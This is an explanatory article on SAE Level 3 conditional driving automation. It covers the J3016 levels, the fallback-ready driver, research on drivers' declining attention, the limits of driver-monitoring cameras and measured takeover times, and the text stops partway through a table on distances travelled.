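# Why Level 3 conditional driving automation proved a troublesome middle step

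## What does Level 3 ask of the car and of the driver?

In Level 3, or conditional, driving automation, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and the person in the driver's seat may look away from the road to read or watch a film. When those conditions end or something fails, the car signals and the person must drive again. Honda obtained limited approval for such a system in Japan, and Mercedes-Benz followed in Germany with Drive Pilot (Schwindt-Drews, Storms et al., *Acceptance and Trust*, 2023). Mercedes withdrew Drive Pilot in 2026.

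Level 3 is one of six levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5, defined in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard better known as J3016. SAE International is an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries. The standard defines terms but imposes no requirements on carmakers, and a car can meet the definition of Level 3 whether or not it is safe.

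### The six levels and the two boundaries that matter

J3016 classifies a system by how it divides the work of driving between human and machine. This work consists of the moment-to-moment tasks of steering, accelerating and braking, watching for and responding to other vehicles and obstacles, planning manoeuvres such as overtaking, and signalling. It does not include choosing the destination or route. Systems that act only for an instant, such as automatic emergency braking, do not count as automation, so a Level 0 car may have them.

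| Level | SAE's name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and car, one task each | Driver | Driver | Set conditions |
| 2 | Partial automation | Car | Driver | Driver | Set conditions |
| 3 | Conditional automation | Car | Car | Driver, on request | Set conditions |
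| 4 | High automation | Car | Car | Car | Set conditions |
| 5 | Full automation | Car | Car | Car | Wherever a typical driver could drive |

The fallback is whoever must act when the system can no longer drive, either because a part has failed or because the car is about to leave its operating conditions. Those conditions, which engineers call the "operational design domain", are the roads, speeds, weather and traffic the system was designed for. They can be narrow, and one of SAE International's examples is a system that works only on motorways, in low-speed traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction work.

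A level applies to the function in use at a given moment, not to the whole car. The same car may offer Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 steering on the open motorway, a Level 3 function for traffic jams and Level 4 parking, and the driver has different duties under each.

At Level 3, the duty to watch passes from the driver to the car. A Level 2 system steers and keeps its distance, but the driver has to supervise it, watching continuously to catch events it cannot recognise, without being prompted. The Level 2 driver also judges whether the road is suitable for the system. A Level 3 system has to make that judgement itself. It must work only within its operating conditions, detect when they are about to end, and warn the driver in time.

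A Level 3 system can rely on the driver to take over when something goes wrong, but a Level 4 system must be able to bring the car to a safe stop whenever necessary, without help from anyone on board. Some Level 3 systems can do this part of the time, for instance when there is a clear hard shoulder beside the lane. SAE International still classifies a system as Level 3, not "almost" Level 4, if it relies on a human even occasionally.

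While the system is on, the person in a Level 3 car is therefore neither a driver nor a passenger. J3016's term for this role is "fallback-ready user", someone who is qualified and able to drive and is receptive to a request to take over. Being receptive is meant to require much less attention than watching. SAE International compares it to noticing a ringing telephone or a fire alarm, which a person can do without having monitored either beforehand.

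### Where the levels came from

The line between Levels 2 and 3 predates J3016 and began as a legal distinction. Gasser, Arzt and colleagues, a project group at Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt), compared degrees of automation with the German Road Traffic Code in *Legal consequences of an increase in vehicle automation*, published in German in 2012 and in English in 2013. They found that the legal difference between the degrees was whether the driver paid permanent attention to driving and was always able to control the vehicle. Partial automation, today's Level 2, met both conditions. A driver who stopped concentrating on the traffic came into conflict with the Code as it then stood.

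The US road safety agency, NHTSA, published its own scheme in 2013, with five levels numbered 0 to 4. Its Level 3 also freed the driver from constant watching but required them to be available for occasional control. SAE International published the first edition of J3016 in January 2014. Its task force largely adopted the BASt levels, renamed them, and added a level for cars with no limits on where they can drive. The US Department of Transportation later used the six levels in its federal policy, which made J3016 the de facto global standard, according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking.

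SAE International revised J3016 in 2016, 2018 and 2021. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), an anniversary review, traces how a vocabulary for engineers expanded to include the human roles. The 2021 edition, written jointly with ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, came seven years after the first. Its chief change was clearer language on the difference between Levels 3 and 4, according to SAE International's announcement, *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021).

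In August 2026 the German standards catalogue still listed that edition, the SAE International text of April 2021, as current. A project to revise the joint ISO/SAE text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, began in August 2023 and has produced a committee draft but not yet a new edition.

### One motorway trip at three levels

A commuter, for example, drives herself onto a German motorway in the morning rush. Her car has a Level 3 system with the same operating conditions as the Drive Pilot system that Schwindt-Drews and colleagues tested. It works on motorways at speeds up to 60 km/h, with another vehicle in front, generally good environmental conditions and no roadworks. When traffic thickens and her speed drops below 60 km/h, the system becomes available. She switches it on and starts a film.

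A driver may not get far into another activity before she has to drive again. In a study of Drive Pilot, thirty people activated the system a little more than five times each on average, for 3.2 minutes at a time. The test stretch was only 4 km long, so activations could well last longer in everyday use, and one in the study lasted 28 minutes. Still, a person who uses such a system in ordinary traffic can expect to switch between driving and letting the car drive several times in one journey.

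While the film runs, she is out of the loop, meaning she no longer follows the driving closely enough to resume it at once. She still has some duties. If a front tyre bursts, she should feel the car pull to one side and take over, whether or not a warning sounds. But she is not expected to notice if the glass drops out of a door mirror.

Then a sign warns of roadworks. The system has to determine from the sign or map data that its operating conditions are about to end, and it issues a takeover request, which can be a light, a sound, a vibration, or a combination. This signal is a "request to intervene" in J3016 and a "transition demand" in UN rules.

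The driver's time budget is the time between the request to take over and the point where the car stops driving normally. SAE International specifies only "at least several seconds", so carmakers have to look for firmer numbers in UN Regulation 157, the rules under which Germany approved Drive Pilot. At 60 km/h, the car travels about 17 metres each second.

Her takeover time is a separate quantity. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, defines it as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually identify that input as a turn of the steering wheel of more than two degrees or a brake pedal pressed beyond 10 per cent of its travel. Some stop timing earlier, when the hands return to the wheel, so different studies do not always measure the same interval. Before her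 first input, our commuter has to leave the film, look up, find out where the other vehicles are and decide what to do. The handover, the full transfer of control from car to driver, lasts longer and ends only when she is driving steadily between the cones.

If the driver does not respond, SAE International describes the car making a controlled stop in its own lane and turning on its hazard lamps. Regulators usually call this a minimum risk manoeuvre. J3016 classes it as a "failure mitigation strategy", which a Level 3 car *may* have but does not need to qualify as Level 3. The stop limits the damage from a missed request, but it also leaves a stationary car in a motorway lane.

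On the same trip at Level 2, the commuter cannot watch a film. The car steers and keeps its distance, but she has to watch the road throughout, see the roadworks sign herself and decide whether the system can cope with what follows. The car may give no warning before it reaches the cones, because the system is not fully responsible for recognising them. Some Level 2 cars will brake to a full stop if the driver gives no sign of supervising, but this does not relieve her of watching the road. She is still the driver if she reads her messages, and doing so is negligent.

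At Level 4 she is a passenger for as long as the system is on, so she can sleep. As the roadworks approach, the car may alert her that she should resume driving if she wants to complete her journey. The alert resembles a takeover request, but safety does not depend on her response. If she stays asleep, the car stops itself, outside the moving lanes where possible, and she arrives late.

A Level 3 system must give up control immediately when the driver takes the controls, since she may be responding to a fault that the car has not detected. A Level 4 system may delay the handover, for example until it has finished a tight bend.

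Level 4 cars exist, and *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take…* (Božović, 2026) uses Waymo's robotaxis as the example. Their use on motorways is less settled. *Waymo recalls robotaxis over software that struggles with police directions* (The Daily Car News, 2026) mentions a Californian ban on Waymo's freeway driving and a nationwide pause on interstate driving.

A bystander could not always tell a Level 3 stop from a Level 4 stop, because a Level 4 car may also halt in its lane if the circumstances allow nothing better. But only the Level 3 car is designed to rely on a human taking over to make the stop unnecessary.

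### Permission to look away, duty to return

Level 3 lets drivers stop paying attention but still relies on them to take over competently within the time budget. Neither Level 2 nor Level 4 combines these conditions. Level 2 drivers must keep watching, so they are supposed to know what is happening when trouble comes, while Level 4 passengers don't need to know because the car doesn't rely on them.

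The comparison with a fire alarm makes it plausible that a person absorbed in a film will notice a loud signal, but responding to a takeover request is harder than leaving a building. The driver has to take over a task already in motion. Under J3016, she also has to decide whether to drive on or stop the car, and for that she needs the knowledge of the road that she was allowed to do without.

A longer time budget for taking over would make the driver's task easier but the car's harder. To give ten seconds' notice, the system has to detect the end of its operating conditions about 170 metres ahead at 60 km/h and about 360 metres ahead at 130 km/h. That may be possible for roadworks with advance signs, but the system may not detect a crash around a bend that early. A radar sensor fails without notice, so the car has to keep driving for those ten seconds with whatever equipment still works.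 A car that could keep driving reliably in every such case and then stop safely by itself would no longer need the human, which would make it a Level 4 car.

Carmakers can also point a camera at the driver to check that she is awake and in her seat. SAE International considers such monitoring useful mainly at Levels 2 and 3, where people are most likely to rely on the system too much. Monitoring can detect that a user has stopped being receptive, but it cannot make her receptive again. A Level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep is still, by definition, the fallback-ready user, because the level is based on the role the manufacturer intended her to perform.

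## Do drivers stop paying attention when the car drives itself?

Most people pay less attention once the car is driving, and the change shows within a few trips. A Level 2 driver who does this is already failing to supervise the car. Level 3 allows drivers to pay less attention, so they fail only if they cannot take over when asked.

Researchers usually measure either drivers' failure to supervise the car or their failure to take over on request, but not both. Counting how often drivers glance at a phone in a Level 2 car shows how well they supervise, but not whether they could respond to a takeover request. A driver who takes over smoothly when asked may not have been supervising the car at all beforehand.

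### Why attention fades

The best-known explanation comes from industrial control rooms. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a process can make the human part of the work harder. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate everything they can and leave operators the tasks they don't know how to automate. Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018), an aviation blog's commentary on the paper, quotes her description of these leftovers as "an arbitrary collection of tasks". Level 3 follows this pattern because the car drives itself in slow traffic on a well-marked motorway but leaves roadworks, heavy rain and missing lane markings to the human.

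Automation also gives the human less practice for the moments when they have to take over. Bainbridge cited studies of plant operators who had to move a process from one level to another. Experienced operators did it smoothly and in few actions, while inexperienced ones made the process swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills decline without use, so an expert who mostly monitors may come to perform like a beginner. The same could happen to a driver who leaves most of her motorway driving to the car, though it would probably take months or years to show.

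People are also bad at watching for rare faults. Bainbridge drew on vigilance experiments published in 1950, which showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog post that shares her paper's title, quotes the passage as a caution against relying on a driver to take over a self-driving car in an emergency. The caution applies most directly to Level 2. Poor vigilance matters less at Level 3, provided the car signals the driver in time.

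Drivers trust the system more after each trip on which nothing goes wrong. This is a reasonable way to learn about a machine, but it works badly for rare failures. After two hundred faultless commutes, a driver has good reason to relax, but she has never experienced a situation in which she had to intervene. Wörle and Metz, in *Misuse or abuse of automation?*, describe the result as complacency, the assumption that all is well when a dangerous situation could arise, and note that it is more common when a system is highly reliable. Drivers may therefore supervise a Level 2 system less closely when a carmaker improves it without perfecting it.

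Having too little to do makes drivers tired. In the research that Wörle and Metz review, drivers tired faster, and became more tired, in automated driving than when they drove themselves, both in simulators and on real roads. Reading or watching something can hold off the drowsiness, but Level 3 drivers are allowed to do this and Level 2 drivers are not. Some experiments found that tired drivers were worse at taking back control from the car, while others found no effect.

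A driver who is not following the traffic also loses track of which lanes are free, who is closing from behind and what the car itself is about to do. Researchers call this knowledge situation awareness. Drivers lose it when they use phones or entertainment systems, and also when their minds wander on a dull road, according to *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*. Rebuilding it takes time. Bainbridge observed that plant operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the state of the process. A Level 3 driver has less to catch up on than a plant operator, but gets only seconds to do it.

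### Drivers who must keep watching

The best evidence on Level 2 comes from people driving real cars for weeks. For *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and MIT lent 29 Boston-area drivers a Volvo S90 for four weeks each. The car's Pilot Assist system steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead, but Volvo intends drivers to keep at least one hand on the wheel most of the time. Analysts reviewed video of the drives and marked when people handled a phone, used the central screen, ate, groomed themselves or took both hands off the wheel.

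Overall, drivers were more likely to be distracted or take their hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist than when driving manually, at least by the last two weeks. The drivers were in three groups because Volvo updated the software twice during the trial. In two groups, the odds of distraction or hands-free driving with Pilot Assist rose between the first two weeks and the second two. In the third, they were high from the start. On motorway-type roads, with or without automation, that group spent 22.6 per cent of its driving time on distracting tasks, compared with 13.4 and 11.8 per cent in the other two.

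This result is surprising because the third group's cars had the most insistent warnings to hold the wheel. But the researchers had also changed the training, which mainly covered the system's limits for the earlier groups and its benefits for the third. With nine or ten people in each group, we cannot tell whether the training, the software or the individuals made the difference. The trial also measured only visible behaviour, not whether a distracted driver would have missed a hazard.

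In *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (a US charity), Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) gave Level 2 cars to 30 people who had never used automation and followed them for six to eight weeks. Before and after this period, the drivers took a test in which they responded to a repeated signal while driving. Slower responses suggest that driving is taking up more of their attention. At first, driving with automation took more effort than driving without it, presumably because the drivers were watching both the road and an unfamiliar system. Weeks later this effort had fallen, at least on the easier stretch of road.

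Over the same weeks the cars issued more and more warnings, which suggests that drivers were supervising them less closely. Side activities increased too, but the researchers could not tie the increase to the automation. The drivers may simply have grown comfortable with multitasking in these particular cars. Trust did not appear to affect how attentive people said they were, which is evidence against growing trust as the full explanation. The drivers also showed some judgement by using the automation less when the driving was demanding. Taking the IIHS and AAA studies together, it is fairly safe to say that drivers supervise Level 2 systems less closely within weeks, but much less certain how far the automation is responsible.

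Some drivers go much further. In interviews that Wörle and Metz cite, 21 of 103 Level 2 users said they had tricked the car into letting them take their hands off the steering wheel, for example by hanging a weight on it. In September 2026 a US congressman, Raja Krishnamoorthi, asked the transportation secretary what regulators would do about Tesla owners who sleep with Full Self-Driving switched on. Despite its name, the system is Level 2, and the driver is responsible throughout, according to Tesla's manual.

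Krishnamoorthi was responding to NBC News, whose reporters had found 43 videos of Tesla drivers, 17 of them posted in 2026. The headline of the report by Popa (2026), *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, describes all 43 as asleep, but the text describes them as "asleep or otherwise distracted". The videos can't show how common this is, since people film and post what is striking, but they do show that some owners sleep at the wheel of a car that needs constant supervision. One owner told NBC that he does this: "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away."

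When a driver fails to supervise a Level 2 system, there may be no backup. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes a crash on an urban expressway in December 2022. On a clear night with good street lighting, a car with its Level 2 system on approached a construction zone marked with cones and signs. It braked and steered only at the last moment and hit an engineering vehicle. The driver had relied too much on the system, and the car had given no warning.

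Keeping a driver's eyes on the road does not solve the problem either. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues put 106 people on a test track in cars with highly reliable automation that they had to supervise. After half an hour, the vehicle in front pulled out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 drivers in the crash count (28 per cent) still drove into the object while looking at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent these crashes.

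These drivers saw the obstacle but did not understand that they had to act. They expected the car to handle it because it had handled everything else. People on a test track may also assume that the experimenters will keep them safe, so the share could be lower on a real road. Still, the result makes it hard to define supervision as just watching the road. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, reports a milder version of the same delay. Participants mostly anticipated hazards when driving manually, but with Level 2 automation they began to respond significantly later, with less time left before a collision.

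The test-track crashes count against Level 2 more than Level 3. Those 21 people lacked only the knowledge that they had to act, which a takeover request gives a Level 3 driver. The request doesn't help in emergencies that the driver is supposed to notice unprompted, such as a burst tyre. Victor and colleagues concluded that designers should either build automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the car needs an active one. Level 3 follows neither recommendation, since it relies on a driver who may be inactive.

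### Drivers who may look away

Most experiments on automated driving cover only the first hour or two of use. L3Pilot, an EU-funded project on Level 3 and Level 4 cars, studied longer use. Its prototypes were not ready for people to use freely on the road, so Metz, Wörle and colleagues (2020), in *Repeated Usage of an L3 Motorway Chauffeur*, invited about thirty drivers to a moving simulator on six different days. The simulated Level 3 system drove at up to 130 km/h and changed lanes by itself. It gave 15 seconds' notice before roadworks, heavy rain, missing lane markings and motorway exits.

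The drivers could bring a book, a phone or breakfast, and choose whether to use the system. The researchers read them the German traffic law that lets drivers turn away from the traffic but requires them to stay alert enough to take over. Four of the drives lasted about half an hour, and these showed how behaviour changed.

| Share of time with the system on | First session | Sixth session |
|---|---|---|
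| Doing something other than driving | 68% | about 80% |
| Doing something that occupied the hands | 32% | 63% |
| Looking at the road | 30% | 20% |

Most of the change had happened by the fourth session. Trust rose until then and dipped slightly afterwards. The drivers also reported feeling safer and having less need to monitor the road. They still paid some attention, looking up more often when the car was overtaking. They were slightly sleepier after each half-hour drive than before it. None of this was misconduct, because Level 3 does not require drivers to monitor the road while the system is driving.

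Level 3 drivers must be able to take back control when needed, and these drivers did so fairly well. They rated only seven of 433 takeover situations as dangerous, and observers judged only one takeover critical, in the first session. But in each session, between 56 and 69 per cent of takeovers contained errors, mostly jerky steering, passing too close to something, crossing lane markings or forgetting to indicate. Performance did not clearly improve or worsen with experience, so looking away more did not make the drivers noticeably worse at taking over.

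That is reassuring only for easy cases. The researchers chose ordinary situations, and a navigation message announced some of them in advance, so drivers often took over before the car prompted them. Fifteen seconds is also a long time to take over. The study provides little evidence about whether a driver who looks up from a film can avoid a crash ahead.

Wörle and Metz report that 14 of the 30 Level 3 drivers fell asleep at least once during the two remaining drives, according to recordings from electrodes on the scalp. Both drives were dull 90-minute trips, and participants started one of them at six in the morning after at most four hours of sleep. On that drive, 25 of 86 takeover requests came while the driver was asleep. The researchers had not expected anyone to sleep at Level 3, though they had thought people in a parallel group using a Level 4 system might.

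Ignorance of the rules explains little of this. After the first drive, 17 of the 30 said they would sleep at least occasionally if they owned such a car, and 11 of those 17 knew that it was not allowed. Twelve of the 17 fell asleep during the study, compared with two of the other 13. People were more cautious in interviews, where only seven of 22 said they would sleep in reality. One said she would first want to know the route well and to find that "the system never asked me to take over". Her trust would then rest on the absence of takeover requests, so she would be sleeping on a route where she had never practised a takeover.

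The drivers who fell asleep did not do badly when they woke. When heavy rain ended the automated stretch, 11 drivers who were willing to sleep were asleep as the car signalled, and observers marked seven of them down only for minor imperfections. Of the ten drivers who were unwilling to sleep and were awake, seven made more serious errors. Wörle and Metz suggest that some people wake up better than others and know this about themselves. One participant was a paramedic, used to napping on call. But these groups were very small, the situations were again easy, and the same researchers had earlier found considerably worse takeovers after people woke from stable sleep.

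The study also used a simulator, where falling asleep is harmless. Wörle and Metz acknowledge that people would probably perceive more risk on a real road. In their terms, a driver *misuses* automation by relying on it uncritically, while a designer *abuses* it by automating without regard to the effect on the user. They think sleeping at Level 3 could count as either, since the driver breaks a rule but the automation helps make her sleepy.

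Some of the disengagement may also matter less than it seems. In his University of Leeds doctoral thesis, *The Human Factors of Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, Louw (2017) used a simulator to take drivers out of the loop to varying degrees. He hid the road behind light or heavy artificial fog and gave some drivers another task as well. When the fog lifted, the drivers had to judge for themselves whether to take over, so their role was between answering a Level 3 takeover request and supervising a Level 2 system.

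Within three seconds, the groups no longer differed in where they were looking. The drivers who had been furthest out of the loop took longest to respond in critical events, but once they did, they controlled the car no worse than the rest. However, drivers coming out of automation handled critical events worse than those who had been driving manually. In the first such event, 19 drivers crashed and 54 did not. Drivers evidently look back at the road before they are ready to deal with what is there.

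Not everyone stops paying attention as readily, and the clearest counter-example comes from real traffic. In *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) studied eight Dutch driving assessors, who train driving examiners. Each sat at a dummy steering wheel in the back of a Renault Espace, with a live view of the road on a screen, while a professional driver hidden behind a partition drove the car. Researchers call this a Wizard-of-Oz study because a hidden person plays the part of the machine. The assessors said aloud what they were thinking as the car went through traffic jams.

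The researchers had told the drivers they didn't need to watch the road while the system was on. With few exceptions, such as one man who briefly checked his phone, they watched it anyway. They kept checking the mirrors, and when the car asked them to take over, many immediately looked for the cause, sometimes without finding one. "Hands-off, brain-off; for me that doesn't work," said one driver. They also took control 43 times without a request, sometimes because the car had left a large gap and was holding up the traffic behind.

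These unprompted takeovers fit an objection to the tradition that began with Bainbridge. According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), specialists tend to treat variability in human performance as a liability to control, even though few of their own solutions would work without it. An assessor who takes over because the car's polite driving is annoying everyone behind it adds something the system lacks. A driver watching a film can't do that, although safety at Level 3 is not supposed to depend on it.

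The study is a weak guide to ordinary drivers, and Bazilinskyy and colleagues do not offer it as one. They chose assessors to find out what good practice looks like. One participant attributed his alertness to his job, and another thought that ordinary drivers would check their mirrors less. Talking aloud about the traffic also keeps people focused on it, and the sessions averaged little more than an hour. The results show that people can stay attentive in a Level 3 car for that long. The L3Pilot drivers, who had a free choice and came back six times, are the better guide to what buyers would do. L3Pilot's later overview, *L3/L4 long-term study about user experiences* by Metz, Wörle and colleagues, draws on a simulator, a Wizard-of-Oz car and on-road pilot tests, and also concludes that people get used to such systems and come to trust them.

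### What a monitoring camera can detect

The obvious remedy for inattentive drivers is to monitor them. Reagan and colleagues think their results support this, and Wörle and Metz recommend monitoring that detects when a driver is falling asleep. A camera can track the direction of the eyes, the position of the head, and how much of the time the eyelids are closed. It could catch a lapse like that of the backup driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in the Phoenix area in 2018. According to *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*, she had been watching television on her phone.

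Some cars use steering wheel sensors instead or as well, but these are cruder. A driver can text with one hand and still pass the check by keeping the other on the wheel. Tesla users interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* also complained of the opposite error, in which they got prompts to put their hands on the wheel when their hands were already there.

Cameras can also lose track of drivers. *Adaptive automation*, a simulator experiment, found that its eye tracker sometimes lost sight of drivers' eyes, more often with some drivers than others. Drivers may also try to fool the camera. Popa reports that Tesla owners use sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of themselves propped in front of the lens.

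Better cameras may fix much of this, but they would not have helped the 21 drivers who crashed on the test track. Those drivers were looking at the obstacle, so a gaze monitor would not have flagged them, and no camera can detect whether a driver has understood that she needs to act.

At Level 3, a driver absorbed in a film correctly passes the camera's check, but the image of her face does not show how long she would need to work out what the traffic is doing. Sleep is easier to detect, but can still be confused with rest. One L3Pilot participant expected to close his eyes and relax while fighting off sleep, which looks much like a nap from the outside. The researchers could tell the difference with electrodes, but carmakers can't realistically ask customers to wear them.

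People perform worse for a while after waking, an effect sleep researchers call sleep inertia. If a car sounds an alarm only once the driver is asleep, she may take the wheel before she is fit to drive, so the monitor has to detect drowsiness before she falls asleep.

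## How long does a driver need to take back control?

A driver who hears an urgent alarm usually steers or brakes within two to three seconds. When nothing is urgent, drivers have taken from two to more than 25 seconds to take back control, and their steering has taken 35 to 40 seconds to settle. These figures differ partly because they cover different parts of the handover under different degrees of urgency.

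### From the signal to steady driving

The commuter watching her film has to notice the takeover request, look up, put her hands on the wheel and a foot on the pedals, and work out what to do before she makes her first deliberate input. These stages overlap, and she may have her hands on the wheel before she knows the reason for the request.

Researchers have measured takeover time to nearly all of these points, the earliest being when the driver's eyes reach the road. Liang and colleagues excluded times that ended when the driver's hands reached the wheel, partly because two experiments had found that people get physically ready in about the same time regardless of traffic. Presumably the time they need to understand the scene and decide varies more.

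The measured time can vary greatly depending on which driver action stops the clock. On a test track in Virginia, Blanco, Atwood and colleagues (*Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts*, 2015) gave 25 drivers a mild alert that grew more urgent in stages. The 20 who were looking away from the road looked up or moved a hand or foot after 0.6 seconds on average, but the full group of 25 took 17 seconds on average to take back control.

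Researchers usually measure takeover time from the takeover request, but in some experiments they measure it from the moment a hazard appears or the automation switches off.

### What makes drivers slower

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of results, covering 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Its 520 mean takeover times, one for each group or condition, averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, where people had little reason to hurry. Some of the studies concerned Level 2, but the average for Level 3 and above was almost the same, at 2.80 seconds.

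To find out what lengthens takeover time, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same experiment, so that other influences stayed constant.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time | Studies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s | Six or more |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s | Six or more |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 s | Five or fewer |
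| Other traffic present | +0.49 s | Five or fewer |
| Reading or watching something hands-free | +0.29 s | Six or more |
| Request the driver can anticipate | −0.54 s | Five or fewer |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | Six or more |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | Five or fewer |

Drivers take longer to take back control when they have more time available. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction from older research on braking, between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they think they need to. A driver with time to spare checks her mirrors and adjusts her seat before taking over. *The impact of N-back-induced mental workload and time budget on takeover performance* (Goodridge, Gonçalves and Arabian, 2026) also describes the effect of this time budget as clear, whereas earlier findings on mental workload conflict.

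The delay caused by holding a device matters more for Level 3 because people like to keep their hands busy while the car drives, as the L3Pilot drivers did. Zhang and colleagues recommend forbidding handheld activities wherever a takeover could be urgent, and suggest showing films on a mounted display instead.

Practice makes the published average takeover times shorter than they would be in everyday use. Most of the 129 experiments tested the same people under several conditions, so many of the recorded takeovers came from drivers who had done one a few minutes earlier. A car owner who has not been asked to take over for weeks is more like a participant facing the first request. Age had no consistent effect, perhaps because older drivers compensate for slower reactions by being more cautious or less absorbed in other activities.

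Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages, in which the effects of these influences multiply. The model gives 2.15 seconds for an urgent takeover with an audible request, a hands-free visual task and no other traffic to consider. Holding a device multiplies this time by 1.26, having to allow for other road users by 1.20, and low urgency by 1.59. With all three, the estimate is about 5.2 seconds.

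That is still an average, so it gives little information about the drivers most likely to crash. Takeover times are right-skewed, with most people clustered at the quick end and a few taking far longer. Groups with slower averages also vary more from person to person. A driver who never responds has no takeover time to record, so the average leaves out the worst failures. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their analysis to set a safe time budget.

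### Where the 17 seconds came from

The 17-second figure that people often quote as the time a driver needs to take back control comes from only one of the three test-track experiments in Blanco and colleagues' report for NHTSA.

The first experiment tested Level 2. Twenty-five drivers wrote emails and looked things up on a tablet until an alert prompted them to take control. With a light alone they took 4.8 seconds on average, and some missed the milder yellow light. When the seat vibrated as well, they took 1.3 seconds.

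In the second experiment, also at Level 2, the experimenter made the car drift out of its lane. Drivers who got an alert regained control in 2.4 seconds on average. The experimenter had to tell only one of these 54 drivers to act, compared with 23 of the 49 who got no alert. This is good evidence for one part of the Level 3 idea, that a clear signal can get a driver who is not watching to take back control.

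Only the third experiment simulated Level 3. Another 25 drivers, free to watch films or play games on a tablet, rode in a Lexus with prototype automation at up to 72 km/h. They experienced three alerts, one in each half-hour session. The 17-second figure came from the staged alert. For its first 20 seconds, this alert only asked drivers to prepare for manual control, with a countdown on the screen. A spoken instruction then told them to switch off the automation.

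Fourteen of the 25 drivers took over before the car instructed them to, and the slowest did so about four seconds after the instruction.

The same people were much faster when the alert was urgent. They regained control in 2.3 seconds on average when there was no visible danger, and in 2.1 seconds when the car ahead swerved and revealed a cardboard box. Nobody hit the box. The alert came about ten seconds before they would have reached it, and their car also braked by itself.

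The 17 seconds therefore shows how drivers use the time they are told they have. *Moving Ahead with Vehicle Automation* (Blanco, 2015), a presentation of the project's results, reported that the email or film becomes the main task, and drivers feel obliged to finish it before attending to the car. This does no harm under a 20-second countdown, but it becomes dangerous if the car needs help quickly and its signal sounds mild.

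### When nobody is in a hurry

Many Level 3 handovers should be routine, such as when a driver approaches her exit. The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* describes an experiment by the engineers Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton on this kind of handover. They put 26 people in a simulator at 70 mph (113 km/h), with no hazard ahead, and asked them to take over or give back control at intervals of 30 to 45 seconds. The drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over, and were slower when they were busy with something else.

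Even in a session with so many requests, at least one driver took 25 seconds, probably because the situation wasn't urgent. Eriksson warned against applying time budgets from emergency research to non-urgent situations. With only seven seconds' notice, drivers might swerve, change lanes suddenly or brake hard, which is acceptable when it avoids a crash but creates a danger when there was none.

Drivers also need time to drive well after they take over. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) analysed 37 drivers on a simulated motorway at the University of Leeds. In one drive, the automation switched off after every six minutes of use. In another, it switched off if the driver looked away from the road for ten seconds. In both drives, the researchers tracked the steering for a minute after the automation switched off.

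Drivers made few steering corrections for about ten seconds after the handover. Corrections then rose sharply and the car wandered more in its lane, before both settled after 35 to 40 seconds. Merat and colleagues interpret the first ten seconds as a lag before drivers really resumed control. At the speed of the simulated motorway, a car travels about 1.25 km in 40 seconds.

The drivers' gaze was steadier when the switch-offs came at regular intervals, which suggests that expecting a handover helps. But the irregular switch-offs were designed to happen when drivers were looking away, so the comparison can't separate the effect of expectation from the effect of looking away. Forty seconds is probably too high an estimate for a planned Level 3 handover, in which the driver can look around before the car stops driving, but it may be about right for a sudden one.

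### Taking over after sleep

Level 3 does not allow drivers to sleep, but some will, and there is little evidence on how much longer they need to take back control after waking. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers with their eyes closed took 1.19 seconds longer, but that figure rests on five or fewer studies, and a person with closed eyes may be wide awake. They could not analyse drowsiness because researchers had often not recorded it. They gave a driver asleep at the wheel as an example of a takeover time so extreme that averages provide no information about it.

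The L3Pilot researchers' results were mixed. They show that some people can wake and take over within 15 seconds when little is at stake, but they don't establish how much time a carmaker should give drivers to do so.

Takeover time may also be the wrong measure here. A driver who wakes and grabs the wheel after three seconds has a short takeover time, but sleep inertia may impair her judgement for some time afterwards.

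### What ten seconds means on the road

Ten seconds is a natural figure to test because the UN rules on Level 3 also use it. The table shows how far a car travels in ten seconds and over three other intervals, assuming it holds its speed.

| Time | At 60 km/h | At 95 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
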